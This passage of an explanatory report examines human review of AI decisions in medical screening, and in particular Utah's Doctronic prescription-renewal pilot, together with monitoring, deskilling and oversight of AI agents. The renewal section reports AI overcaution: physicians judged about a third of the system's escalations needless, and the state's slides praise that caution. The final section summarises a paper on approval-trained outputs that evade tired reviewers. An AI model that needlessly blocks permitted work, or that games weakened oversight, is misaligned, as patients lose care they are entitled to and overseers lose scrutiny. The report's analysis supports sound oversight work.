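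The gain must have come from the AI support for reading the other third, since an unread mammogram can't reveal a cancer. As in MASAI, the help given to readers outweighed whatever the programme lost elsewhere. With ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points, but with three-dimensional scans neither changed much.

The reported increase in detection had a p-value below 0.001. If the researchers had split the women into two groups, a difference of that size would have given a p-value of about 0.3, so they must have applied both strategies to the same women. Radiologists therefore still read the mammograms that the AI had cleared, as part of the standard strategy. This protected the women and made the comparison precise. But a cancer that the AI and both standard readers missed would appear only later, and the reported results do not include interval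 cancers.

Negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who have no cancer, can make unread mammograms look safer than they are. Like the elusion rate in legal document review, it looks good whenever cases are rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a US study in which AI rated 58% of ordinary mammograms as low risk, with a negative predictive value of 99.8% to 99.9%. Clearing every woman in MASAI's control group without reading any mammograms would have given 99.3%, because only 0.67% had a cancer that appeared at screening or in the next two years.

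The safety of leaving a group unread also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. An upgrade can improve the ranking of cancers that radiologists already find without improving it for the ones they miss. It can also change which women's mammograms go unread.

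Removing a given share of readings may save hospitals a smaller share of their radiologists' time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that reading a screening mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds. It found that halving this work in Norway would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they spend much of their time on other tasks, such as examining women with symptoms.

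### Cervical slides, chest X-rays and eye photographs

Some medical systems have gone further than breast screening and let software issue results without any human reading. The oldest example is cervical screening, in which laboratory staff look for abnormal cells on a slide. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap, which scanned slides and ranked them by how likely they were to be abnormal. Laboratories could file up to 25% of successfully scanned slides as normal without anyone looking at them. They could not use AutoPap for women at high risk, and the software had to select at least 15% of slides for a second human check.

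The approval thus capped the number of unread slides and moved some of the saved effort to the riskier ones. In *The AutoPap System for Primary Screening in Cervical Cytology* (1998), Wilbur and colleagues compared AutoPap with ordinary laboratory practice on about 25,000 slides. They tested whether the whole process, including the human checks, found abnormal slides at least as well as the existing one, so AutoPap did not have to be free of errors. Experts settled the disagreements, so the reference standard was their reading of the slides rather than the women's later health.

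The British MAVARIC trial used a stronger standard, confirming serious precancerous changes by biopsy. Kitchener and colleagues (2011) reported the trial in *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology*. They tested AutoPap's successor and a rival system on samples from more than 73,000 women. Reading with automated help found 8% fewer of the confirmed changes than manual reading. Yet in routine screening, fewer than 1% of these changes were on slides that AutoPap's successor would have left unread.

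Most of the loss must therefore have come from slides that people still examined, but only in the areas the software chose, rather than from the safest slides, which no one examined. The trial had biopsy results only for women whom at least one method had referred, so it could not count abnormalities that both methods missed.

Software that reports normal chest X-rays has removed a smaller share of the work. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to issue such reports without a radiologist. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues ran it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Chest radiologists had re-read the images to set the reference standard.

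ChestLink would have reported 130 of the X-rays, or 8.5%, as normal. The specialists considered ten of these (7.7%) abnormal, one of them critically so. ChestLink therefore missed under 1% of all abnormal X-rays, while the original hospital reports had missed 28%. The software left the other 91.5% of X-rays to radiologists because it released a report only when its confidence was very high, and because 72% of the study's patients had an abnormal X-ray. A clinic with healthier patients might be able to release more. The study did not follow the patients, so it can't show whether any of the ten came to harm.

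Diabetic eye screening no longer needs a human reader when the software returns a usable result. Diabetes can damage the retina at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs taken in an ordinary doctor's surgery. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, and no expert has to look at the photographs first.

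*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on 819 people with diabetes. A specialist centre set the reference standard from more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes. IDx-DR had to detect more than 85% of people with disease beyond the mildest stage and clear more than 82.5% of the others. It detected about 87% and cleared about 90%. Only 198 people had disease beyond the mildest stage, so the true detection rate could plausibly be between 82% and 91%.

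About one in eight people with the disease received a false all-clear. This is acceptable only because the disease usually develops slowly and the test is repeated after a year, so a miss often means a delay rather than a lost chance of treatment. Many of the patients might not otherwise have seen an eye specialist. The trial did not track how many people came back for the repeat test, which a clinic would need to know before relying on that test.

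### Where later outcomes are missing

Later diagnoses can serve as a reference standard because they are made whether or not the screening reader spotted the disease. A woman with a false all-clear will probably develop symptoms, see a doctor and be recorded in a cancer registry, even if nobody at the screening centre notices or admits the mistake.

A later cancer does not prove that someone misread the earlier image. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Others may have been invisible or grown since. Researchers therefore compare the number of interval cancers under two procedures instead of treating each one as an error. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because invisible cancers should be about equally common in both groups.

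The long wait for results is a serious drawback. The MASAI trial screened its first participants in April 2021, but its interval cancer results were not published until January 2026, after researchers had already tested a newer version of the software. Hospitals can reduce the problem by storing mammograms and running new versions on them once the outcomes are known, as Lång and colleagues planned to do with MASAI's images. This makes it possible to check a new version's scores in days, but not its effect on the radiologists who see them.

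Many high-stakes decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. If a prison refuses to release an inmate whom software rated as high risk, nobody can find out whether he would have reoffended. When Spanish police protect a woman because of a high VioGén score and no attack follows, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. An insurer that refuses an operation may learn that the patient's health declined, but not how she would have done with the operation.

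In these cases, mistaken refusals stay hidden. Organisations can still learn from their approvals, because they can see whether released inmates reoffend and how patients do after approved treatment. But these people differ from those who were refused, so their outcomes are a poor guide to whether the refusals were right. Medicare patients who have the procedure despite a refusal and then appeal are also an unusual group.

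An insurer could get better evidence by approving a small random share of the requests that the AI would refuse, then comparing those patients with similar patients whose requests it refused. This would cost money, and the insurer would find it hard to defend if the refused patients came to harm. Prisons could hardly use this method, because they would have to release high-risk inmates at random.

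Other decisions have a knowable right answer, but later events don't reveal it. A benefits office that overpays someone by mistake may never hear about it, and a document that a lawyer's software wrongly rejected stays in the archive. The organisation has to look for these errors by auditing samples of its decisions. Prescriptions are harder to classify. A dangerous drug combination may put a patient in hospital, but doctors can easily blame the illness, and the pharmacy or software company that renewed the prescription may not be told. Measuring these errors from later outcomes requires linking prescription records to hospital and death records, and having a comparable group of patients whose prescriptions a doctor reviewed.

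## Utah's staged removal of physician review for prescription renewals

In Utah, an AI system made by the company Doctronic decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. The state plans to remove physician review in three stages. The argument for removing it has so far relied mostly on how often physicians agree with the AI, because harm from a wrong renewal is hard to trace.

Doctronic needed the state's permission because only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test a technology. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

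### How the AI decides on a renewal

A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient opens an account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software matches the name on the label to the patient and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions.
3. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had.
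4. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician.

The AI must pass a request on if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. If the software can't match a patient to the prescription, it gives the patient an email address for technical support.

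The AI may renew about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. These limits don't depend on the AI's judgement. The other triggers work only if the patient mentions the problem or Surescripts shows it.

### The three stages

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
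| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has made it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In stage one, physicians review renewals before they are released. In stage two, physicians still give the state an opinion on every decision, but only after release, so a patient may already have taken the tablets when a physician objects. In stage three, physicians no longer review most decisions, although Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

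Published accounts of these terms differ. The signed agreement sets stage one at 250 patients in total and requires a review of every decision in stage two. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the figure of 250 patients, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes stage one as the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check a 10% sample in stage two.

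The office's director can amend the terms in writing. But in April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the state's medical licensing board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), still described stage two as clinician review soon after each prescription and mentioned random sampling only for stage three. Neither the letter nor Fierce Healthcare mentions an amendment, so Fierce Healthcare's 10% may be the sampling planned for stage three.

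The differences would greatly affect how much physicians review. The agreement's drug list has at least nine groups, so 250 requests per group would total at least 2,250 in stage one. A 10% sample in stage two would cover only about 100 of the 1,000 patients.

The pilot has moved more slowly than early coverage suggested. Fortune (2026) reported in January that an AI was prescribing in Utah with "no doctor required", although stage one required a physician to approve every renewal. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected in July to move to fully automated renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in stage one seven months after launch.

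By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests. Although some patients renew several drugs, these requests very probably came from more than 250 people. The state told the medical board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before stage two begins, so reaching 250 patients may not be enough to end stage one.

### What the first results measured

Doctronic's application cited a comparison of its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Renewing a long-term prescription is a different task, so the pilot's results are more relevant.

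In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages, which the table converts to counts per 100 requests.

| Outcome | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | about 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician accepted the renewal | about 4 |
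| AI recommended renewal and neither physician accepted it | about 2 |
| AI passed the request on and the physician agreed with its caution | about 19 |
| AI passed the request on and the physician thought it overly cautious | about 9 |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. If that figure applies to all of the other 28% of cases, the first physician agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions overall.

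The 91% is an acceptance rate, so it depends on how well the physicians reviewed as well as on how often the AI was right. If the AI never recommended a wrong renewal, physicians would have accepted 91% by questioning 9% of good ones. They would also have accepted about 91% if about 14% of the recommended renewals were wrong and they caught 60% of the errors and questioned 1% of the correct renewals. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and neither the company nor the state has reported what share of errors they caught.

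About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the severity of each disagreement on a published scale, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are reassuring, but they don't cover any errors that the first physician missed.

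### A second opinion only after an objection

The figure rises from 91% to 97% when it includes renewals that only a second physician accepted. Doctronic had a second physician look at the case when the first wanted more information before approving a renewal. In most of these cases, the second physician thought the renewal was appropriate without it.

According to Fierce Healthcare, renewals that the first physician accepted did not go to a second one. The second review could therefore raise the agreement figure, by turning disagreements into agreements, but could not lower it.

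Suppose a second physician had reviewed all the recommended renewals and, like the first, had accepted 91 out of every 100. For the share accepted by at least one physician to match the published 97%, the second would have to accept six of the nine that the first questioned. The second's other 85 acceptances would be renewals that the first had also accepted, so both would accept only 85, and the second would question six that the first accepted. Reporting only the 97% would hide those six.

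The same procedure would lead to more wrong final decisions in the running example. Reviewers there overrode 300 wrong outputs and 95 correct ones out of 10,000. Suppose an equally good second reviewer sees only those 395, makes mistakes unrelated to the first reviewer's, and can restore the AI's output. This reviewer restores 94 of the 95 correct outputs, but also 120 of the 300 wrong ones. The acceptance rate rises from 96.05% to 98.2%, and wrong final decisions rise from 295 to 321.

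Second opinions on disputed cases can still save patients from needless requests for information and show how much reviewers differ. But according to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic has publicly described the result as 97% agreement with human doctors. The figure that fits that description is 91%. To find out how many bad renewals the first physician accepted, Doctronic would need a blind second reading that included accepted renewals.

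### Agreement between physicians

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, many of the disagreements with the AI may reflect differences between physicians rather than AI errors.

The slides give no figures for this comparison, and the published results aren't enough to calculate them. In the example where two physicians each accept 91 of 100 renewals, they agree with each other on 88: the 85 that both accept and the three that both question. That would roughly support the state's statement. But if the second physician accepted all 91 that the first had approved, the two would agree on 94, more than the 91 on which the first agreed with the AI.

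Using only the disputed cases would produce a misleading baseline. The two physicians agreed with each other in only about a third of those cases, which had been selected because someone found them doubtful. A fair baseline would need two physicians to assess the same random sample independently.

The slides also describe the system's overcaution as good, but Doctronic sees it partly as room for improvement. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If tuning affected only the escalations that physicians thought unnecessary, the AI would renew about 81 of every 100 requests instead of 72.

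The AI can't identify those in advance, so a looser threshold would probably also release some requests that physicians thought needed a doctor. The 91% agreement rate might not apply to the newly approved requests, because the AI had previously rated them as doubtful. Doctronic would need to test the tuned system on new cases, with physicians checking the extra renewals before they reached a pharmacy.

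### The figures from October

In October 2026 the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published figures that Doctronic had given the state for January to September. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of their report, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, and both physicians objected to 13 reviewed renewals that raised safety concerns.

The third number, 13, has no clear denominator. Dividing it by all 2,317 requests gives 0.6%, but most of those requests did not end in a renewal by the AI. Dividing it by 600 gives 2.2%, and the true figure would be higher because the AI completed fewer than 600 renewals. This second estimate assumes that physicians reviewed every completed renewal and that the 13 were among them. It is also unclear what "completed" means, since physicians had to approve every renewal in stage one.

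The earlier results are roughly consistent with a total below 600. If 3% of the recommended renewals were accepted by neither physician, 13 such cases would correspond to about 430 renewals. But the two sets of results cover different periods, and the 13 may include only cases in which both physicians objected on safety grounds.

If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of all 2,317 requests, it would have made about 1,670 recommendations. The 72% rate therefore can't apply to all requests unless it later fell sharply or many recommendations never led to a completed renewal. It probably covers only requests that reached a clinical decision, since some patients may have given up, asked for a drug that wasn't on the list or failed the identity check. Patients who drop out or fail a check still need their medicine, so they also count toward the service's performance.

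The 13 renewals that both physicians objected to are more likely to undercount the wrong renewals than overcount them, because an error is counted only if both physicians catch it. If each physician catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will object to only 36% of wrong renewals, and 13 joint objections would suggest about 36 wrong renewals. If both always catch the same 60%, the estimate is about 22. These figures are illustrative, because the physicians' actual catch rate is unknown.

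Doctronic also reports no adverse events. The agreement requires it to report only harm it becomes aware of, so without hospital records this is weak evidence of safety.

### How much the stages could prove

Even if physicians missed no errors and found none, the first two stages would support only the upper limits on the error rate given earlier, 1.2% for 250 patients and 0.3% for 1,000. The 0.3% limit would also require that Doctronic not change the system in the meantime.

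These limits apply to the average error rate across all renewals. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, stage one averages little more than one patient per drug. If 25 patients take blood thinners and all their renewals are correct, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 11%. Requiring 250 patients in each group of medicines, as Nonalgorithmic describes, would be a much stronger test because it could support a limit of 1.2% for each group.

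If the 97% came from 250 renewals, there were seven or eight that neither physician accepted. Treating those as errors gives a statistical upper limit on the error rate of between 5% and 6%, not counting any errors the physicians missed.

Stage three would add little information at the present volume. The service completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most 67 a month on average, so a monthly review of 5% to 10% would cover three to seven renewals. The number reviewed will grow if the service does, but the agreement sets no minimum.

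The agreement also doesn't set a minimum score that Doctronic must reach on any benchmark. The stage one benchmarks include the AI's approval rate, its agreement with physicians and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without technical problems. Later stages add measures such as how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. State officials can therefore decide after seeing the results whether to use the 91% or the 97% figure, and whether it is good enough.

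Another Utah pilot shows that a numerical threshold was possible. For prescription renewals by the company Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires an agreement rate above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would have met the 98% requirement.

Legion's pass marks allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000. If every disagreement was an error and physicians missed none, these results would support upper limits on the error rate of about 3.6% and 1.6%. But the company would also pass if physicians approved everything. And if two physicians agree with each other only 91% of the time, a third physician in the AI's place would probably fail. Setting a mark for the error rate instead, measured by blind review, would avoid both problems.

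### Objections from the medical board

In an April letter, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the state had told them about the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, because doses may need adjusting, side effects and new drug interactions may appear, and a drug may stop working. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment could spend years on the wrong treatment.

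State officials refused the next day. Their main reason was that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the AI's questions covered side effects, interactions and effectiveness. They also invited the board to help assess agreement rates and escalations.

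Full physician review is a reasonable defence of stage one, as long as the physicians have enough information to notice errors. It doesn't address the board's concern about later stages, when the AI will renew prescriptions without a physician's approval. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

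The board's comparison also needs evidence. Many ordinary renewals involve no thorough reassessment, even though one would be better than a short questionnaire. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that clinicians covering for a colleague often approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill of some drugs without a prescriber's approval. The office acknowledges that there are limited data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. Neither side therefore knows whether the AI makes more errors than the process it would replace.

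Delaying a renewal can also harm patients, for example if someone runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting weeks for an appointment. The office cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. This is a good reason to test a faster service, but according to the status page, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later stages.

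### Information that neither the AI nor the reviewer has

The most serious criticism of the results is that public documents don't show that the AI has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, as Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues noted in an August 2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

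Suppose a hospital diagnoses a patient with kidney disease and tells her to stop one of her tablets. Surescripts may still show the prescription as active. If she doesn't mention the diagnosis, the AI finds no conflict and recommends renewal. A physician who reviews only what the AI gathered will probably agree, and so will a second physician. Doctronic's records will then show agreement on a renewal that could harm her.

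The published 97% has this limitation because it counts renewals that a physician found appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered". The first physicians' requests for more information may have been the most useful part of the review. When a second physician decides that the information is unnecessary, nobody finds out whether it would have changed the decision.

In its memorandum, the office accepts much of this criticism. It says that a Surescripts record shows what pharmacies dispensed, whereas a full health record may contain test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergies and discharge notes. It also acknowledges that such information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the pilot's focus.

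The office decided not to require access to health records, because this would exclude some patients who have no regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and that the company record why patients decline. Patients could refuse both and still use the service.

One of the office's reasons is that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list's inclusion of metformin for diabetes, for which the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant, and levothyroxine for thyroid disease, which Nonalgorithmic notes needs blood tests for safe use. The memorandum also recommends new laboratory requirements for several other drugs on the list.

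For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, Doctronic would have to ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures. Any worrying answer would send the request to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and current test results would have to be on file. A physician would have to see the patient after about 90 days and then twice a year. The diuretic chlorthalidone would require a recent blood test and a physician's visit. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and according to the later slides, one drug has come off the list.

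These rules are better targeted than a general agreement threshold. For drugs where a missing fact could cause serious harm, they require that fact instead of relying on a reviewer to notice that it's missing, though they help only with dangers that experts have anticipated.

A physician's name may also remain on renewals that no physician has read. Under the agreement, the state won't discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber while relying on the AI. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the office found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed removing the disclaimer and the cap for renewals in the pilot.

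### The independent review

When the pilot began, the state had no plan for an independent evaluation, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, in which Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute summarises criticism by the health law scholar Michelle Mello. The state has since started such an evaluation, and its slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing Doctronic's figures.

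The reviewers' independence from the company addresses an important weakness, but the review's value will depend on what they read. If they checked only Doctronic's arithmetic, they would confirm the 91% and 97% figures but not learn whether the renewals were right. If they reread only the disputed cases, they would again leave out the errors that the first physician missed.

There are fewer than 600 completed renewals, so the ten clinicians could review all of them blind, at about 60 each. They should also see the patient's full health record wherever the patient consents, because a reviewer with only the chatbot's notes would miss the same facts as the AI. Patients who share their records may differ from those who refuse, so the clinicians would need to report how many cases they could check in full.

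A separate sample of escalated and abandoned requests would show whether patients got their medicine from a physician or went without.

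## Keeping confidence after review has been cut

Once Utah's pilot reaches its third stage, physicians will check only a small share of renewals each month. An organisation that cuts review like this loses three things. The first is the corrections, whose value it can estimate beforehand. In the running example, reviewing the 7,000 released outputs would have introduced slightly more errors than it removed, so nothing was lost by skipping it. The second is expert judgements on those outputs, without which the organisation won't notice if their error rate later rises unless it checks for one. The third is practice for its experts, whose skills it will need if it ever has to bring review back.

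### What to monitor

The main part of a monitoring scheme is a continuing blind audit of a random sample of released outputs. This takes experts' time, so organisations also watch signals that need less of it.

Software can track the AI's inputs daily without an expert, for example by measuring the mix of drugs requested or the share of forms with missing fields. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats a shift in the data and a loss of performance as separate problems to test for. An insurer may get more claims from older patients without its AI becoming less accurate. If a new guideline changes the right dose of a drug, the requests look the same as before but the AI's old answers are wrong. A shift in the inputs is therefore a reason to check more cases, but its absence doesn't show that the system still works.

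The override rate on outputs that people still review is another signal, though it can change because of the AI, the cases or the reviewers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with AI models that grade other AI systems. It suggests regularly running the grader on a fixed set of cases labelled by clinicians to see whether the grader's behaviour has changed. An organisation can do the same with its main AI and use seeded errors to check its reviewers. If both give steady results while overrides rise, the cases have probably changed. Fixed cases gradually stop resembling current ones, so they can't replace the random audit.

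Complaints can reveal a problem that a small audit misses, especially when several people report the same one. But people complain about a refused claim far more readily than about an overpayment, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that decisions are correct. Outcomes such as hospital admissions are better evidence but may take months or years to appear.

The organisation also needs a written rule for restoring review. It should state which result requires this, which outputs a person must check again and who gives the order. Managers should agree on the rule before the cut, because afterwards they will be reluctant to give up the savings. For a fatal dosing error, one confirmed case should be enough. The organisation must also be able to carry out the order. At three minutes each, checking 7,000 outputs again takes 350 hours, so an organisation that has let its reviewers go would have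 to stop releasing outputs instead.

### What 50 cases a month can detect

Suppose experts who never miss an error check 50 released outputs a month. At an acceptable error rate of 1%, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one error that month. If the rate triples to 3%, the chance rises to 78%, so they would still find no errors in more than a fifth of months. If they caught only 60% of the errors in the outputs they checked, the 78% would fall to 60%.

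A control chart helps to separate real changes from chance. The simplest kind plots each month's errors against a limit that the count would rarely reach if nothing had changed. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart also uses evidence from earlier months. For this audit, the organisation could keep a score that starts at zero. Each month it would add the number of errors found and subtract one, without letting the score fall below zero. The one it subtracts is midway between the 0.5 errors expected at a 1% error rate and the 1.5 expected at 3%. If the alarm sounds at a score of 3, three months in a row with two errors each will set it off, although none of those months looks alarming alone.

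The table compares five rules. It assumes that the error rate jumps to 3% and stays there.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Average time to a false alarm at 1% | Average time to an alarm at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in a month | 2.5 months | 1.3 months |
| Two or more errors in a month | 11 months | 2.2 months |
| Three or more errors in a month | 6 years | 5.3 months |
| Cumulative score reaches 2 | 4 years | 3.8 months |
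| Cumulative score reaches 3 | 15 years | 5.7 months |

Restoring review after any error would interrupt a good system every few months. The cumulative score with a limit of 3 takes slightly longer to detect a change than a rule of three errors in a month, but it gives less than half as many false alarms.

No alarm rule can detect a rise in the error rate quickly from 50 checked cases a month. If an organisation releases 7,000 outputs a month, an error rate of 3% instead of 1% adds 140 errors a month, or about 800 before the last rule in the table raises the alarm. Checking 200 cases a month, with an alarm at six or more errors, would reduce the average delay to under two months and give a false alarm about once every five years.

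*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, describes CUSUM charts as effective for detecting subtle, gradual changes. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used one in a simulation to track the share of cancers that software found. The chart clearly showed a lasting drop halfway through, but each of its 200 points was based on a batch of 1,000 cases, far more than most organisations could pay experts to check.

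### Model updates

An audit's results apply to the version of the AI that produced the outputs. Suppose experts find no errors in 550 outputs from one version and none in 50 from the next. Together, the 600 cases would support an upper limit of 0.5% on the error rate, but the new version's 50 cases support only 5.8%. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, an audit of 50 cases a month covers at most 150 cases per version, so the upper limit cannot fall below 2% even if experts find no errors.

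Small changes to an AI system can matter as much as a new model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial AI systems that write medical notes, in which a second AI checked a list of possible errors. Changing only the second AI's instructions raised the share it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Abou Mrad and colleagues also warn that a vendor may update the underlying model without changing the product's name. A contract should therefore require the vendor to announce changes in advance.

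After an update, the organisation can keep more human review until the new version passes an audit. It can also restart the cumulative score at 2 instead of zero, so that it takes fewer errors to set off the alarm. If the new version has an error rate of 3%, this cuts the average delay before the alarm from 5.7 months to 3.

### Whether experts lose their skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

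*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

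This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths, so they couldn't check whether the examinations had become more hurried. The fall was also concentrated among the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

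Doctors using the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Either the doctors had become worse and the software made up for only part of the decline, or the patients or working conditions had changed, and the study's data don't show which. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy barely changed.

A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal.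 Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23%.

Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian count also left out small growths, which may have accounted for most of the fall in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues mention a third study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although the doctors may have improved naturally in that time.

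*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study. None of this research tested people who review finished AI outputs. A claims officer who now sees only doubtful cases may stay good at judging them but forget what a normal claim looks like, or may lose no skill.

### "AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop"

Someone overseeing an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, needs to stay alert, follow what the agent is doing and know the work well enough to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that relying on AI weakens all three abilities, so "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial automation in 1983. As machines improve, their operators get less practice and are less ready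 for the rare case that needs them.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, developers will reward such outputs. These are harder to scrutinise, so the next reviewers will check even less.

They propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
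| Friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, or must verify a step with serious consequences |
| Design of decisions | The agent asks for approval only where judgement matters, and presents related actions together |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Managers track review times and override rates, and plant known errors |
| Training and exercises | Experts regularly do the task without AI |
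| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Design of roles | Reviewers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving and have no volume targets |

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must follow and authorise as they happen. Better explanations and logs, which others expect to solve the problem, can be wrong, and a tired reviewer may not read them. Mitchell and colleagues also dispute the objection that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary, because training on human approval can't be relied on to achieve this if the people giving the approval have stopped paying attention.

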